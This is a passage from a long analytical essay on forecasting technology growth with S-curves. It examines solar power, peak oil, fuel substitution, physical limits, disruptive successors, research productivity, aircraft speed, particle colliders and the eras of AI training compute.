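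Modellers also built limits on growth into their assumptions. Wagenvoort examined the models behind the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which, like the IEA's, have underestimated solar. Many set a minimum cost for solar panels, and in several the 2050 cost is still well above the actual 2023 cost. A group of scenarios capped the rise in the renewable share of electricity at 1.4 percentage points a year, a limit that actual growth has exceeded since 2022. Other models add a cost for connecting variable power to the grid, or use high discount rates, which count against technologies whose costs are mostly upfront.

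Each of these limits reflects a real obstacle. But with constant yearly additions, capacity grows in a straight line and its percentage growth falls from the first forecast year. The modellers therefore put the inflection point at the present, as early logistic fits tend to do, even though they didn't fit an S-curve.

### The fall of 2026

Solar growth did slow in 2026. The IEA expects additions of 547 GW, 14% less than in 2025, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. BloombergNEF, a research company, forecast 649 GW as late as August but has since cut this to 556 GW. The IEA calls this the first decline in more than a decade, and SolarPower Europe, an industry association, calls it the first in over 20 years. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) dates the last decline to 2018.

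The main cause is a rule change in China, where solar and wind producers must now sell at market prices, which are far below what they received before. According to the IEA's review, developers rushed to install panels before the change took effect in June 2025. Some of the installations in the 2025 record would therefore otherwise have come in later months, which makes the drop look larger than the change in the underlying trend. BloombergNEF also sees several large markets approaching saturation, with solar plants having to switch off for more hours to protect the grid. That problem will remain after the effects of the rush have passed.

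If 2025 was the inflection point of a logistic curve, the ceiling would be twice the capacity in the middle of that year, or about 5,000 GW. The IEA's forecast doesn't fit such a curve, because it reaches about 6,400 GW by 2031. It has annual additions returning to their 2025 level of 632 GW in 2030, while the growth rate of capacity falls from about 0.26 in 2025 to 0.10 in 2031. The earlier bias-corrected curve, which reaches 9,035 GW in 2030, now looks much too high, because it would require adding about 1,400 GW a year from 2027 onwards.

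### Hubbert's peak and the second curve

Oil forecasts start instead from the fact that the amount in the ground is finite. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, reasoned that yearly production must rise from zero, peak and return to zero, and that total production cannot exceed the amount of recoverable oil. Cumulative production then follows an S-curve, with its inflection point in the year of peak production. Hubbert took the curve's ceiling from geologists' estimates instead of fitting it to production data. He predicted that American production would peak around 1965 if 150 billion barrels were recoverable and around 1970 if 200 billion were, so a third more oil delayed the predicted peak by only five years.

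American crude oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to 5.0 million by 2008. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock to release the oil inside. Production passed the 1970 record in 2018, at about 11 million barrels a day, and exceeded 13 million in 2024.

A logistic curve for cumulative production, with a ceiling of 200 billion barrels and annual production peaking in 1970 as it actually did, gives 2.3 million barrels a day for 2008 and 1.2 million for 2018. Actual production in 2008 was more than twice that, even before shale oil mattered much, partly because Alaska had added a large new source in the late 1970s. By 2018 it was about nine times what the curve gives. The country has now produced about 250 billion barrels in total, more than Hubbert's higher ceiling.

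Hubbert predicted the date of the peak correctly but underestimated the ceiling. The date depended mainly on fields that companies were already exploiting, while the ceiling also depended on methods that nobody had yet made profitable. A single logistic curve gives production only one peak, so no choice of parameters could have produced the second rise. An analyst in 2005 would have seen 35 years of falling production that appeared to support the single curve.

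For the world as a whole, Hubbert got even the date wrong. He expected production to peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues charted the many forecasts that followed by publication date and predicted peak year, and found that forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production kept increasing. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère expected conventional oil production to start declining within ten years. Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of Hubbert's at Shell, put the world peak at Thanksgiving 2005. World oil demand still grew by 0.7% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*.

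The forecasters had good reasons for their view: plenty of data, a finite resource and one famous success. Some were also nearly right about the narrower category of conventional crude oil, which the IEA's 2010 outlook concluded had probably peaked in 2006. Shale oil, oil sands and other sources then filled the gap. As with transistors per die and per package, the answer depends on whether the measure includes the successor.

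### Fuels that were supposed to replace one another

Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, tried to model the successors explicitly. Their 1979 report, *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, treats wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as competitors for shares of one market. The model leaves out prices, reserves and policy.

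For two competing fuels, the model is the ordinary logistic curve, which the Fisher-Pry transform turns into a straight line. With more fuels, the shares have to add up to 100%, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic handle this as follows:

1. Each new fuel gains share along its own logistic curve.
2. Each old fuel, once in decline, loses share along another logistic curve.
3. One fuel in between receives whatever the others leave over. Its share levels off and bends downwards as newer fuels grow, until it too enters logistic decline and the next fuel takes its place.

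The model fit the century before the 1970s very well. Coal had replaced wood, and oil had then replaced coal, along nearly straight lines on the transformed scale. A new fuel took about a century to grow from a marginal share to a dominant one. Extending the lines implied that coal would become a minor fuel soon after 2000, that gas would overtake oil and supply about half of the world's energy or more in the early twenty-first century, and that nuclear power would eventually take over from gas.

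None of this happened on schedule. Coal still supplied about a quarter of the world's commercial energy in 2000 and nearly 30% a decade later, largely because of China's industrial growth. Gas has stayed at roughly a quarter. In Wagenvoort's figures for useful energy (what remains after losses in delivery and use), nuclear power levelled off at about 4.5% around 1995 and has since fallen to about 3%. Fossil fuels together have stayed near 80% for 30 years.

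The 100% ceiling applies to all fuels together, so it is of little use in predicting how far any one of them will rise. Nuclear power had only about 2% of the market when Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote, so its trend line was based on very little data. The model also treats every gain for one fuel as a loss for another, which is true of shares but not of quantities. Oil's share has declined while its consumption has increased, and the IEA reports that all major fuels grew in 2025. Predicting how much coal the world will burn therefore requires a forecast of total energy demand as well as of coal's share.

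### One shape for 120 technologies

Instead of modelling the competition, Wagenvoort asked whether past adoption curves share a common shape. From 1,362 historical series, Wagenvoort and colleagues selected 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, each of which had reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling. The curve that they chose is the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, whose growth rate is

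k(1 - (y/L)^β)

Here β sets the asymmetry, and β = 1 gives the logistic curve. Wagenvoort found that β = 2/3 works well for all the series, and that differences between the β values fitted to individual technologies were compatible with estimation error.

With β = 2/3, the inflection point comes at 46% of the ceiling, between the Gompertz curve's 37% and the logistic curve's 50%. Growth slows earlier and more gradually than on a logistic curve. At 10% of the ceiling the growth rate has fallen by 22%, compared with 10% on the logistic, and the climb from 50% to 90% takes about 14% longer than from 10% to 50%. The larger early drop should make the bend somewhat easier to detect, but real growth rates are usually too noisy for this to help much.

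When each series is rescaled by its own ceiling, growth rate and timing, a common curve accounts for 93% of the variation. This is strong evidence that the series share a shape, but not that their growth could have been predicted, because the rescaling uses the complete record. The selection also favours successful technologies, since the data would omit one that stalled early and disappeared, or a recent one that is spreading slowly. The second omission may partly explain why newer technologies appear to spread faster.

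To test forecasts, Wagenvoort cut each series off early and predicted the rest. The method is Bayesian. It starts from a range of plausible values, called the prior, and narrows it as data come in. With data up to 5% of the ceiling, the median forecast was typically within a factor of two of the later values, in some cases many decades ahead. Only 68 of the 120 series had enough early observations for this test. The asymmetric curve forecast better than the logistic at every range, while the Gompertz curve was strongly biased downwards.

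A forecast is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of outcomes fall inside its 90% intervals. The original intervals were too narrow, especially at the upper end, so Wagenvoort widened them by an amount based on the errors in these tests. The values for β, the persistence of the noise and the widening all come from the same 120 technologies, so the test is not fully independent. Leaving out one technology at a time changed the widening very little.

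### Nuclear power and other awkward cases

Wagenvoort also tried the method on energy technologies chosen because they were likely to make it fail. With data up to 1974, when nuclear power was growing quickly, the median forecast for 2024 is about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy, but the actual figure is about 2,500. That is within the 95% interval, though far into its lower tail. With data up to 1984, the forecast is reasonably good because the slowdown was visible by then.

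Wagenvoort treats nuclear power as a case of outside disruption, citing the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Growth fell after each accident, and after Chernobyl it dropped from about 15% to 5% a year. The accidents probably do not fully explain the slowdown, since American utilities had already cut their orders sharply in the mid-1970s, when construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. Whatever the cause, the 1974 data contained no sign of the slowdown, and only a wide forecast interval could allow for it.

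Oil was easier to forecast. With data up to 1979, just before a large fall in production, the median forecast ended up about 20% too high. With data up to 1985, the errors stayed below 15%, but every later value was above the median forecast.

In 30-year tests, gas and hydropower both rose above the prediction intervals of a curve with a fixed ceiling. Their ceilings moved because world energy use has grown by about 2% a year for a century, so a mature fuel with a constant share of it keeps growing in absolute terms. A curve whose ceiling rises by 2% a year stayed close to the actual values, but it would fail for nuclear power, which has declined slightly.

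### What an outside ceiling adds

An analyst can at least ask how much of today's energy demand solar power could meet. In 2024 solar panels generated about 2,200 terawatt-hours, or 7% of the world's electricity. They supplied 2.4% of the world's useful energy, which totals about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year.

Wagenvoort puts solar's long-run growth rate at 0.32 per year, a doubling every 2.2 years. On a logistic curve with that early growth rate, solar would reach half its ceiling after about 8 years if the ceiling is today's electricity generation, or after about 12 if it is today's useful energy. The second ceiling is more than twice as high but delays the halfway point by only about four years.

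An error in the estimated ceiling affects forecasts for later dates more than earlier ones. Wagenvoort calculated when solar capacity would reach the milestones in the IEA's scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050. Raising the assumed ceiling from 26,000 GW to 40,000 GW moves the date for reaching 5,500 GW from 2030 to 2029, but moves the date for reaching 24,200 GW from 2049 to 2039.

The timing is uncertain even when the ceiling is known. In another test, Wagenvoort set each technology's ceiling to the value estimated from the full historical record, then predicted when the technology would reach half of it. With data up to 2.5% of the ceiling, the median prediction was 7.9 years too late. With data up to 10%, it was 1.6 years too late, but the 68% intervals contained the actual year for only 33% of the technologies. Widening the intervals raised this to 55%, still short of 68%.

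### Solar and wind in 2050

For the main forecast, Wagenvoort let the data and the prior determine the ceiling. The table gives the results in useful energy per year.

| | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Level in 2024 | 1.9 PWh | About 2 PWh |
| Share of the eventual ceiling reached, median | 2.2% | 43% |
| Share of the eventual ceiling reached, 90% interval | 0.3% to 14% | 12% to 63% |
| Median forecast for 2050 | About 80 PWh | About 5 PWh |
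| 90% interval for 2050 | 13 to 470 PWh | 4 to 17 PWh |

The forecast for wind is narrower because its growth has begun to slow, so the data contain some information about its ceiling. Solar's growth up to 2024 was almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential. Its finite ceiling therefore comes mainly from the prior, which reflects how other technologies developed. When Wagenvoort used a much more pessimistic prior, the median fell only from 80 to 63 PWh. Letting the ceiling grow with energy demand gave about 60 PWh.

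Wagenvoort backtested the method on solar using data up to 2010, when solar supplied only 0.04% of useful energy. The median forecast was too low, as were the IEA's forecasts, but the method's 95% interval just included the actual value for 2024.

The IPCC scenarios have far less solar power than these forecasts, with a median of 7.7 PWh in 2050. Wagenvoort checked 1,189 of them against the forecast for the combined solar and wind share of electricity. Only 498 were inside the 95% interval in 2030, and 337 stayed inside it in every decade up to 2070. Among those 337, the median year for reaching global net-zero emissions is 2068. The filter selects scenarios that resemble past growth, so it rejects any that start slowly and catch up later.

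The data behind the forecast end before the fall of 2026, which makes the median look demanding. The median corresponds to about 75,000 GW of capacity in 2050. If capacity reaches 6,400 GW in 2031, as the IEA expects, the world would then have to add about 3,600 GW a year on average to reach the median, nearly six times the 2025 record. The low end of the interval, 13 PWh, requires no growth in annual installations. If the world added a constant 600 GW a year, solar would supply about 21 PWh in 2050, ignoring the replacement of old panels.

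Total demand makes the upper end of the forecast, 470 PWh, implausible. If useful energy keeps growing by 2% a year, the world will use about 134 PWh in 2050, and 470 PWh would be three and a half times that. Demand could grow faster, for example because of data centres, but hardly by that much. Capping the forecast at 134 PWh still leaves a tenfold range, from 13 to 134 PWh. The cap also leaves the lower half of the forecast unchanged, because demand limits how much solar power people can use but does not guarantee that they will build it.

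## Which signs outside the curve show that a limit is near or a successor is ready?

Total energy demand set an upper bound on solar power that the solar record alone could not provide. Engineers and historians look for similar outside evidence about performance. They ask how far a device is from what physics allows, what its rivals can already do, how much each improvement costs, and whether suppliers are ready for a replacement. These methods use knowledge of the technology instead of the shape of its trend, so they can in principle give warning of a limit or successor before the trend changes.

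### How far away is the physical limit?

Richard Foster, a director at the consulting firm McKinsey, popularized the S-curve among managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He advised them to work out the physical limit of their technology and to start moving to a successor while the old technology was still improving. Foster plotted performance against the money or work that companies had put in, rather than time. When effort is growing, a chart against time can hide diminishing returns. Suppose performance rises with the square root of total effort, so that doubling performance takes four times the effort. If total effort grows at 0.20 per year, performance grows at 0.10 per year. The chart against time is then a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though each further gain takes more effort than the last.

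A forecaster can use a known limit to calculate how many doublings are left. The lumen is defined so that no lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt, and only pure green light can reach that figure. The efficiency of a lamp that produces 170 lumens per watt can therefore double at most twice.

Most limits are less firm because they depend on a particular design. Optical lithography, which prints chip patterns with light, is a good example. The narrowest lines it can print side by side have a width of

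k × wavelength/NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. In the late 1970s, typical values were a wavelength of 436 nanometres, an NA of 0.28 and a k of 0.8, which gives lines 1,250 nanometres wide. Engineers then improved all three. They reduced the wavelength to 193 nanometres and k almost to its minimum. They also raised NA to 1.35, although it cannot exceed 1 in air, by filling the gap between lens and chip with water. The formula now gives 36 nanometres, and manufacturers got below even that by exposing the same layer more than once. Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995) describes how experts kept predicting the end of optical lithography too early.

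Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, found the same problem in disk drives. In the first part of *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), he compared companies that used the older ferrite recording heads with companies that had moved to thin-film heads. Some had switched because they thought ferrite was nearly exhausted, but Fujitsu and Hitachi kept refining it and reached much higher recording densities. The companies that switched early gained no strategic advantage. Christensen concluded that a curve can flatten because companies believe the technology is mature and stop investing in it.

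Later limits on disk density moved too. In 1997, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that heat would start to erase data at about 40 gigabits per square inch. Their calculation applied to bits that lie flat on the disk. Manufacturers later stood the bits upright, and drives now exceed 1,000 gigabits per square inch.

Progress can also stall long before it reaches a fundamental physical limit. Clock speed stalled because chips overheated, even though transistors could still switch faster. A calculated limit is therefore much more useful for ruling out very long extrapolations than for predicting when a slowdown will happen.

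### A successor that is worse but improving faster

A new technology often starts out worse than the one it replaces. Christensen (2002), in *The Opportunity and Threat of Disruptive Technologies*, compares the performance of both technologies with the performance that customers can use. The newcomer only has to become good enough for the leader's customers, even if it never overtakes the leader.

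Disk drives are Christensen's main example. Around 1980, drives with eight-inch disks held 10 to 40 megabytes, but mainframe makers wanted 300 to 400. Makers of smaller computers bought the drives anyway because they took up less space. Capacity then rose by more than 40% a year, and by the mid-1980s the drives held enough data for the smaller mainframes. Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) adds that newcomers had the advantage in new product architectures, such as the eight-inch drive, but not in new components.

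If both growth rates stay constant, the time until a successor catches up is ln(R)/(g2 - g1), where R is the leader's performance divided by the successor's, g1 is the leader's growth rate and g2 is the successor's. A successor with a tenth of the leader's performance that grows at 0.40 per year, against 0.10 for the leader, catches up in 7.7 years. If the leader's makers respond to the threat by raising its growth rate to 0.20, catching up takes 11.5 years.

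Rival technologies can also overtake each other more than once. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) reports that liquid-crystal monitors first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. Tubes then retook the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony kept investing in tubes, while Samsung backed liquid crystals and became the largest manufacturer of liquid-crystal monitors.

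Faster improvement can be a misleading sign, as car batteries show. General Motors spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells, but lithium-ion batteries won. Sood and colleagues think their forecasting model might have revealed the promise of lithium-ion before 2006. But their own estimates put the growth rate of energy density at 0.19 per year for fuel cells and 0.06 for galvanic cells, the group that includes lithium-ion. A manager who chose by growth rate alone would have backed fuel cells. The group average obscured the rapid progress of lithium-ion, a new member, and energy density does not reflect cost or the lack of hydrogen filling stations.

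More systematic evidence is also mixed. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that researchers have seldom tested Christensen's theory and that his initial work relied mainly on disk drives. It asked experts about 77 of his cases and found that only seven matched all four core elements of the theory. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) studied 36 technologies in seven markets. It found that technologies that started below the old one in performance rarely brought down established firms, and that rival technologies often coexisted for a long time.

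### More research for every doubling

If a technology is nearing its limit, each further improvement should take more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this for computer chips. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers. This number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while they assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate of about 35% a year. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting the whole industry's spending gave a total fall by a factor of 8 to 26.

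As a warning of a limit, this sign would have been present for more than 40 years while the trend continued. It also appeared nearly everywhere they looked, from seed yields to medical research. In their model, the growth rate is

a × A^(-β) × S

where A is the level of the technology, S the research effort, a a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. Chips had a β of only 0.2, the lowest of all their cases, compared with 3.4 for the American economy. Research productivity fell fast in chips because the industry was advancing so quickly, not because it had unusually little room left.

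In the same model, if research effort stops growing when β is 0.2 and the growth rate is 0.35, that rate would take 1/(0.2 × 0.35), or about 14 years, to fall by half. The technology would still become 32 times better in that time, compared with about 150 times on the old trend. A freeze in research budgets would therefore slow progress gradually rather than stop it suddenly.

Some economists doubt that these figures show ideas getting harder to find. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the transistor count by about three million, which makes an 18-fold increase in researchers look modest. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) criticises Bloom and colleagues' assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and finds no evidence for it in their paper or data. If extra researchers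 mostly duplicate each other's work, effort can rise without the problems becoming harder. Bloom and colleagues tested a milder case of duplication, in which doubling the researchers yields 68% more ideas, and found that research productivity in chips still fell by 5.1% a year.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks the patents of American firms over 45 years. Firms produced more patents per unit of research input, but the part of their growth not accounted for by patents declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can file more of them for the same amount of progress. Still, the result means that research costs per unit of growth can rise even when the technology is not exhausted. *Below the Surface* (2026) makes a related point about Moore's law, where physical limits and rising unit costs act together and are hard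 to separate.

Research effort is more informative when compared with the money available to pay for it. Suppose research spending is 15% of an industry's revenue and has to grow three percentage points a year faster than revenue to keep the trend going. After 23 years it will be 30% of revenue, and companies will probably start to drop out well before then. In the early 2000s more than twenty companies could make the most advanced logic chips. Two decades later only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were left.

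### Is the surrounding industry ready?

A new machine is of little use if the parts and materials it needs do not exist. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor's *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016) examines this problem in ten transitions between types of lithography equipment from 1972 to 2009. A lithography machine needs a light source, a lens, a mask that carries the pattern, and a resist, the light-sensitive coating on the chip. Adner and Kapoor asked whether the new machine required new versions of these, and whether better versions could also prolong the life of the old machine.

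| | Better components help the old technology little | Better components help the old technology a lot |
|---|---|---|
| The new technology works with existing components | Fast replacement | The two coexist for a long time |
| The new technology needs new components | The old one holds its position until the missing part arrives, then falls quickly | Slowest replacement |

The ten transitions largely followed this pattern. But they all come from one industry, and Adner and Kapoor classified them after the fact, when it was easier to see which missing component had mattered.

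Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, is a later example. The Dutch company ASML delivered the first research machines in 2006, but chipmakers began using EUV for mass production only in 2018 and 2019. For much of that time, the main obstacle was the light source, which delivered only 10 to 20 watts around 2012. Economical production needed about 250 watts, which ASML demonstrated in 2017. Meanwhile, chipmakers prolonged the life of the old machines with multiple exposures, as predicted in the bottom right cell of the table.

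Engineers reported the power of the EUV light source at conferences, so outsiders could follow this bottleneck. An observer in 2012 could have known that EUV was not about to take over, though not when ASML would solve the problem. A working prototype is therefore weaker evidence that a successor is ready than a prototype with all its supporting parts.

### Do individual technologies follow S-curves at all?

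Using any of these signs to locate a technology on an S-curve assumes that it follows one. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this assumption in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), using performance records for 14 technologies in four markets. They criticised earlier studies for circular definitions that built the expected pattern into the choice of technologies. Their data did not support a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for years, then jumped, and then stayed flat again. Effective Executive's *The Myth of S-Curves* uses such results to warn that a flat period is a poor reason to abandon a technology, because several started to grow again after one.

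In their 2012 study, Sood and colleagues turned this observation into a forecasting model called Step And Wait (SAW). It predicts the size of a technology's next improvement and the wait until it comes. Both predictions combine the technology's own history with the typical behaviour of other technologies. The data cover 25 technologies and 804 technology-years in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, the researchers recorded the best product on sale each year and held out the last five years.

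They compared SAW with eight other methods. These included an exponential, which represents both Moore's law and Kryder's law (a thousandfold rise in hard-disk density every 10.5 years), and the Bass model, an S-shaped formula originally designed to model product adoption. The table gives the median forecast error, with and without extra information such as a technology's age and its number of competitors.

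| Model | Without extra information | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change from the last value | 0.24 | Not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors appear to be in natural logarithms, so 0.20 means a typical forecast was off by about 22%, and 0.45 means about 57%. SAW was the most accurate. Among the methods without extra information, assuming no progress at all came second, ahead of every S-curve and far ahead of the exponential.

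This result depends partly on how the data were built. The best product on sale changes only when a company releases a better one, so the record has steps even if laboratories improve the technology continuously. SAW had or tied for the lowest error on ten technologies. On five of those, its error rounded to 0.00, most likely because it correctly predicted no change in performance.

A method with a low median error can also still be badly wrong about the technologies that matter most. For LED lamps, every method was off by an average factor of at least three. LEDs went on to replace most other kinds of lamp, so they were the lighting technology that a forecaster most needed to get right.

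The study weakens the idea that a single technology's progress slows along a regular curve, giving warning of its limit. If progress comes in irregular steps, a flat stretch of several years may mean that the technology has reached its limit or only that the next improvement has yet to arrive. Because the study fits each technology separately, it does not refute exponential forecasts for an envelope of successive technologies. Lighting as a whole can improve even while incandescent lamps do not.

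### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

The official airspeed record rose with propeller aircraft and then with jets, but it has not been broken since 1976. Propeller aircraft raised it from 204 kilometres per hour in 1913 to 755 in 1939, doubling it about every 14 years. Jets raised it from 975 in 1945 to 3,331 in 1965, doubling it every 11 years. An American SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft set the current record of 3,530 in 1976. Had the trend of the early jets continued after 1976, aircraft would now fly at more than 80,000 kilometres per hour, twice the speed needed to leave Earth.

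Propeller aircraft reached a physical limit on their speed. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft, and as they approach the speed of sound, drag rises sharply and efficiency drops. Engineers understood this in the 1930s, and the speed record for piston-engined aircraft has risen by only about 13% since 1939.

The jet engine was much harder to foresee than the propeller's limit. Germany flew a jet in secret in August 1939. Ten months later, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences still judged the gas turbine too heavy for aircraft. Someone who knew only the published evidence in 1940 could have predicted the end of the propeller trend but not the start of the jet trend.

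For jets too, physics made higher speeds expensive but not impossible. Air that comes to rest against an aircraft heats up to about 120 °C at twice the speed of sound and about 415 °C at 3.3 times. Aluminium weakens at such temperatures, so the builders of the SR-71 used mostly titanium. But the X-15, a rocket aircraft launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 kilometres per hour in 1967. It did not qualify for the record because it could not take off by itself.

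Demand for faster aircraft disappeared. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and that same year satellites began returning photographs from space. In 1961 President Kennedy cancelled plans for a fleet of bombers that would fly at three times the speed of sound, since missiles could do their job. The US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971, and only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The SR-71, which set the last record, was designed in the early 1960s. By 1971, five years before that record, an observer could have noticed that nobody was paying for a faster successor. The curve alone would not have shown this, because earlier records had also stood for several years.

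### Why colliders fell behind their trend

Particle accelerator energies kept growing for longer because physicists kept finding new types of machine. The physicist M. Stanley Livingston plotted the energies of these machines in the 1950s, and physicists still call such a plot a Livingston chart. The Tevatron near Chicago reached 1.8 trillion electronvolts (TeV) in 1986, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reached 13.6 TeV in 2022. Energy therefore doubled about every 12 years over that period, compared with every three years on the earlier trend of a tenfold rise per decade.

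The next step on the old trend was technically within reach. The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas was to reach 40 TeV around the end of the 1990s, almost exactly matching a tenfold rise per decade from the Tevatron. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Europe built the less powerful LHC in an existing tunnel. The immediate cause of the slowdown was therefore cost, along with the politics of paying for it.

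With magnets of a given strength, the energy of the particles in a collider ring rises in proportion to the ring's size. The LHC started up 25 years after the Tevatron, but its main magnets are only about twice as strong. Staying on the trend until 2022 would have required about 7,200 TeV, and reaching that energy with the LHC's magnets would take a ring about 14,000 kilometres around.

Enrico Fermi had made a similar calculation in 1954. He extrapolated the trend to 1994 and arrived at an accelerator that circled the Earth and cost $170 billion. The cost problem was thus visible four decades in advance, but a change in design moved the limit. Fermi assumed a beam hitting a target at rest, and his machine would have produced collisions of about 3 TeV. Colliding two beams head-on made such energies possible in a much smaller ring, and the LHC passed 3 TeV in 2010. Anyone who took Fermi's figure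 as a firm limit would have expected the trend to end far too early.

Toshiki Tajima and John Dawson proposed a possible successor in 1979: accelerating particles on waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In 2019 researchers in Berkeley used this method to bring electrons to almost 8 billion electronvolts over 20 centimetres, roughly a thousand times the acceleration per metre of conventional machines. But a collider would also need many such stages in a row and dense, precisely focused beams many times a second. This supporting technology is missing, much as it was for EUV in 2012, so rapid progress in acceleration alone does not show that plasma accelerators will soon replace conventional ones.

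### Which signs came early enough?

Calculated limits gave good early warning for propellers, where engineers could already measure the loss of efficiency and no one knew how to design a propeller that avoided it. They failed for lithography, disk drives and Fermi's accelerator because people changed something the calculation had held fixed. Before relying on a limit, a forecaster should list what the calculation holds fixed and ask whether anyone is already working to change it.

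Missing components are the most dependable evidence about timing, but mainly because they can show that a successor will not take over in the next few years. Removing the last known bottleneck doesn't prove that the successor is ready, since another may turn up. A successor's faster growth is a weaker sign. By that measure the fuel cell once looked like the likely successor, and plasma accelerators still do. Research effort is nearly always rising, so it becomes a useful warning only when costs start to outgrow the budget, as they did in Texas.

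The loss of a paying customer was the clearest advance sign for both jets and colliders, although it is not among the standard signs of technological maturity. Budgets and cancelled orders are public, so they are easier to observe than work inside a laboratory. But they can change quickly. The Super Collider still had its funding a year before Congress ended the project.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often any of these signs is right. Historians write about Moore's law because it lasted, and about aircraft because their progress stopped abruptly. The 25 technologies in the 2012 study are less famous, and their median growth rate was 0.13 per year, a doubling time of more than five years. Only fibre optics and wireless data transfer came close to Moore's law or exceeded it.

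Failed successors are even less visible. IBM and others spent years developing X-ray lithography, which never reached mass production, and few histories of chipmaking cover it at length. Suppose that one in five promising successors takes over, and that 90% of the winners and half of the losers improve faster than the old technology at first. A successor that improves faster at first then has only a 31% chance of taking over. A collection of success stories would supply the 90%, but not the share of losers that improve faster or the share of successors that take over.

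## Is the growth of AI training compute one trend or several?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Like collider energy, it depends on both budgets and engineering. Chips have improved for decades, but since about 2010 developers have also spent far more on each model. A chart of training compute combines these two processes, and researchers have divided it into eras at different points.

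### How researchers found the eras

The first influential estimate came from OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise in about five years. A later addendum went back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI identified the 2012 change in growth rate by eye from the chart, and its estimates for the older systems could be wrong by a factor of ten.

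OpenAI also described what limited training runs at each stage. Before 2012, few researchers used graphics processors (GPUs). From 2012 to 2014 they mostly trained on one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 on 10 to 100, at which point adding more brought little benefit. New training methods and specialised chips then raised that limit. This account describes a chain of S-curves, although OpenAI did not use that term and relied on knowledge of the field without fitting any curves.

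The 3.4-month doubling trend broke down almost immediately after its last data point, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. If the trend had continued to May 2020, when OpenAI published the language model GPT-3, compute would have grown more than 500-fold. But *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to simulate games, so it was a poor guide to what other models would need.

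Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and divided them into three eras. Training compute doubled every 21 months until 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards. They also saw a separate group of large-scale models emerge in late 2015, whose compute started about a hundred times higher and doubled every 9.9 months.

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI compared several shapes for the trend, including a single exponential, an exponential with one bend, and growth that keeps accelerating. It chose the break date that gave the lowest BIC, which penalises extra parameters, and repeated the fits on 1,000 resampled data sets. The table lists the main estimates, including the current one from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

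| Year of estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Basis for the start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012-2017 | 3.4 months | Visible bend |
| 2022 | Milestone systems | 1952-2010 | 21 months | Start of the record |
| 2022 | Milestone systems of regular scale | 2010-2022 | 5.7 months | History of deep learning |
| 2022 | Large-scale systems | 2015-2022 | 9.9 months | Visible gap |
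| 2024 | Ten largest models at each date | 2018-2024 | 5.8 months | Lowest BIC |
| 2024 | Ten largest language models at each date | 2020-2024 | 5.2 months | Lowest BIC |
| 2026 | Largest language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | Fixed at 2020 |

### How firm are the breaks?

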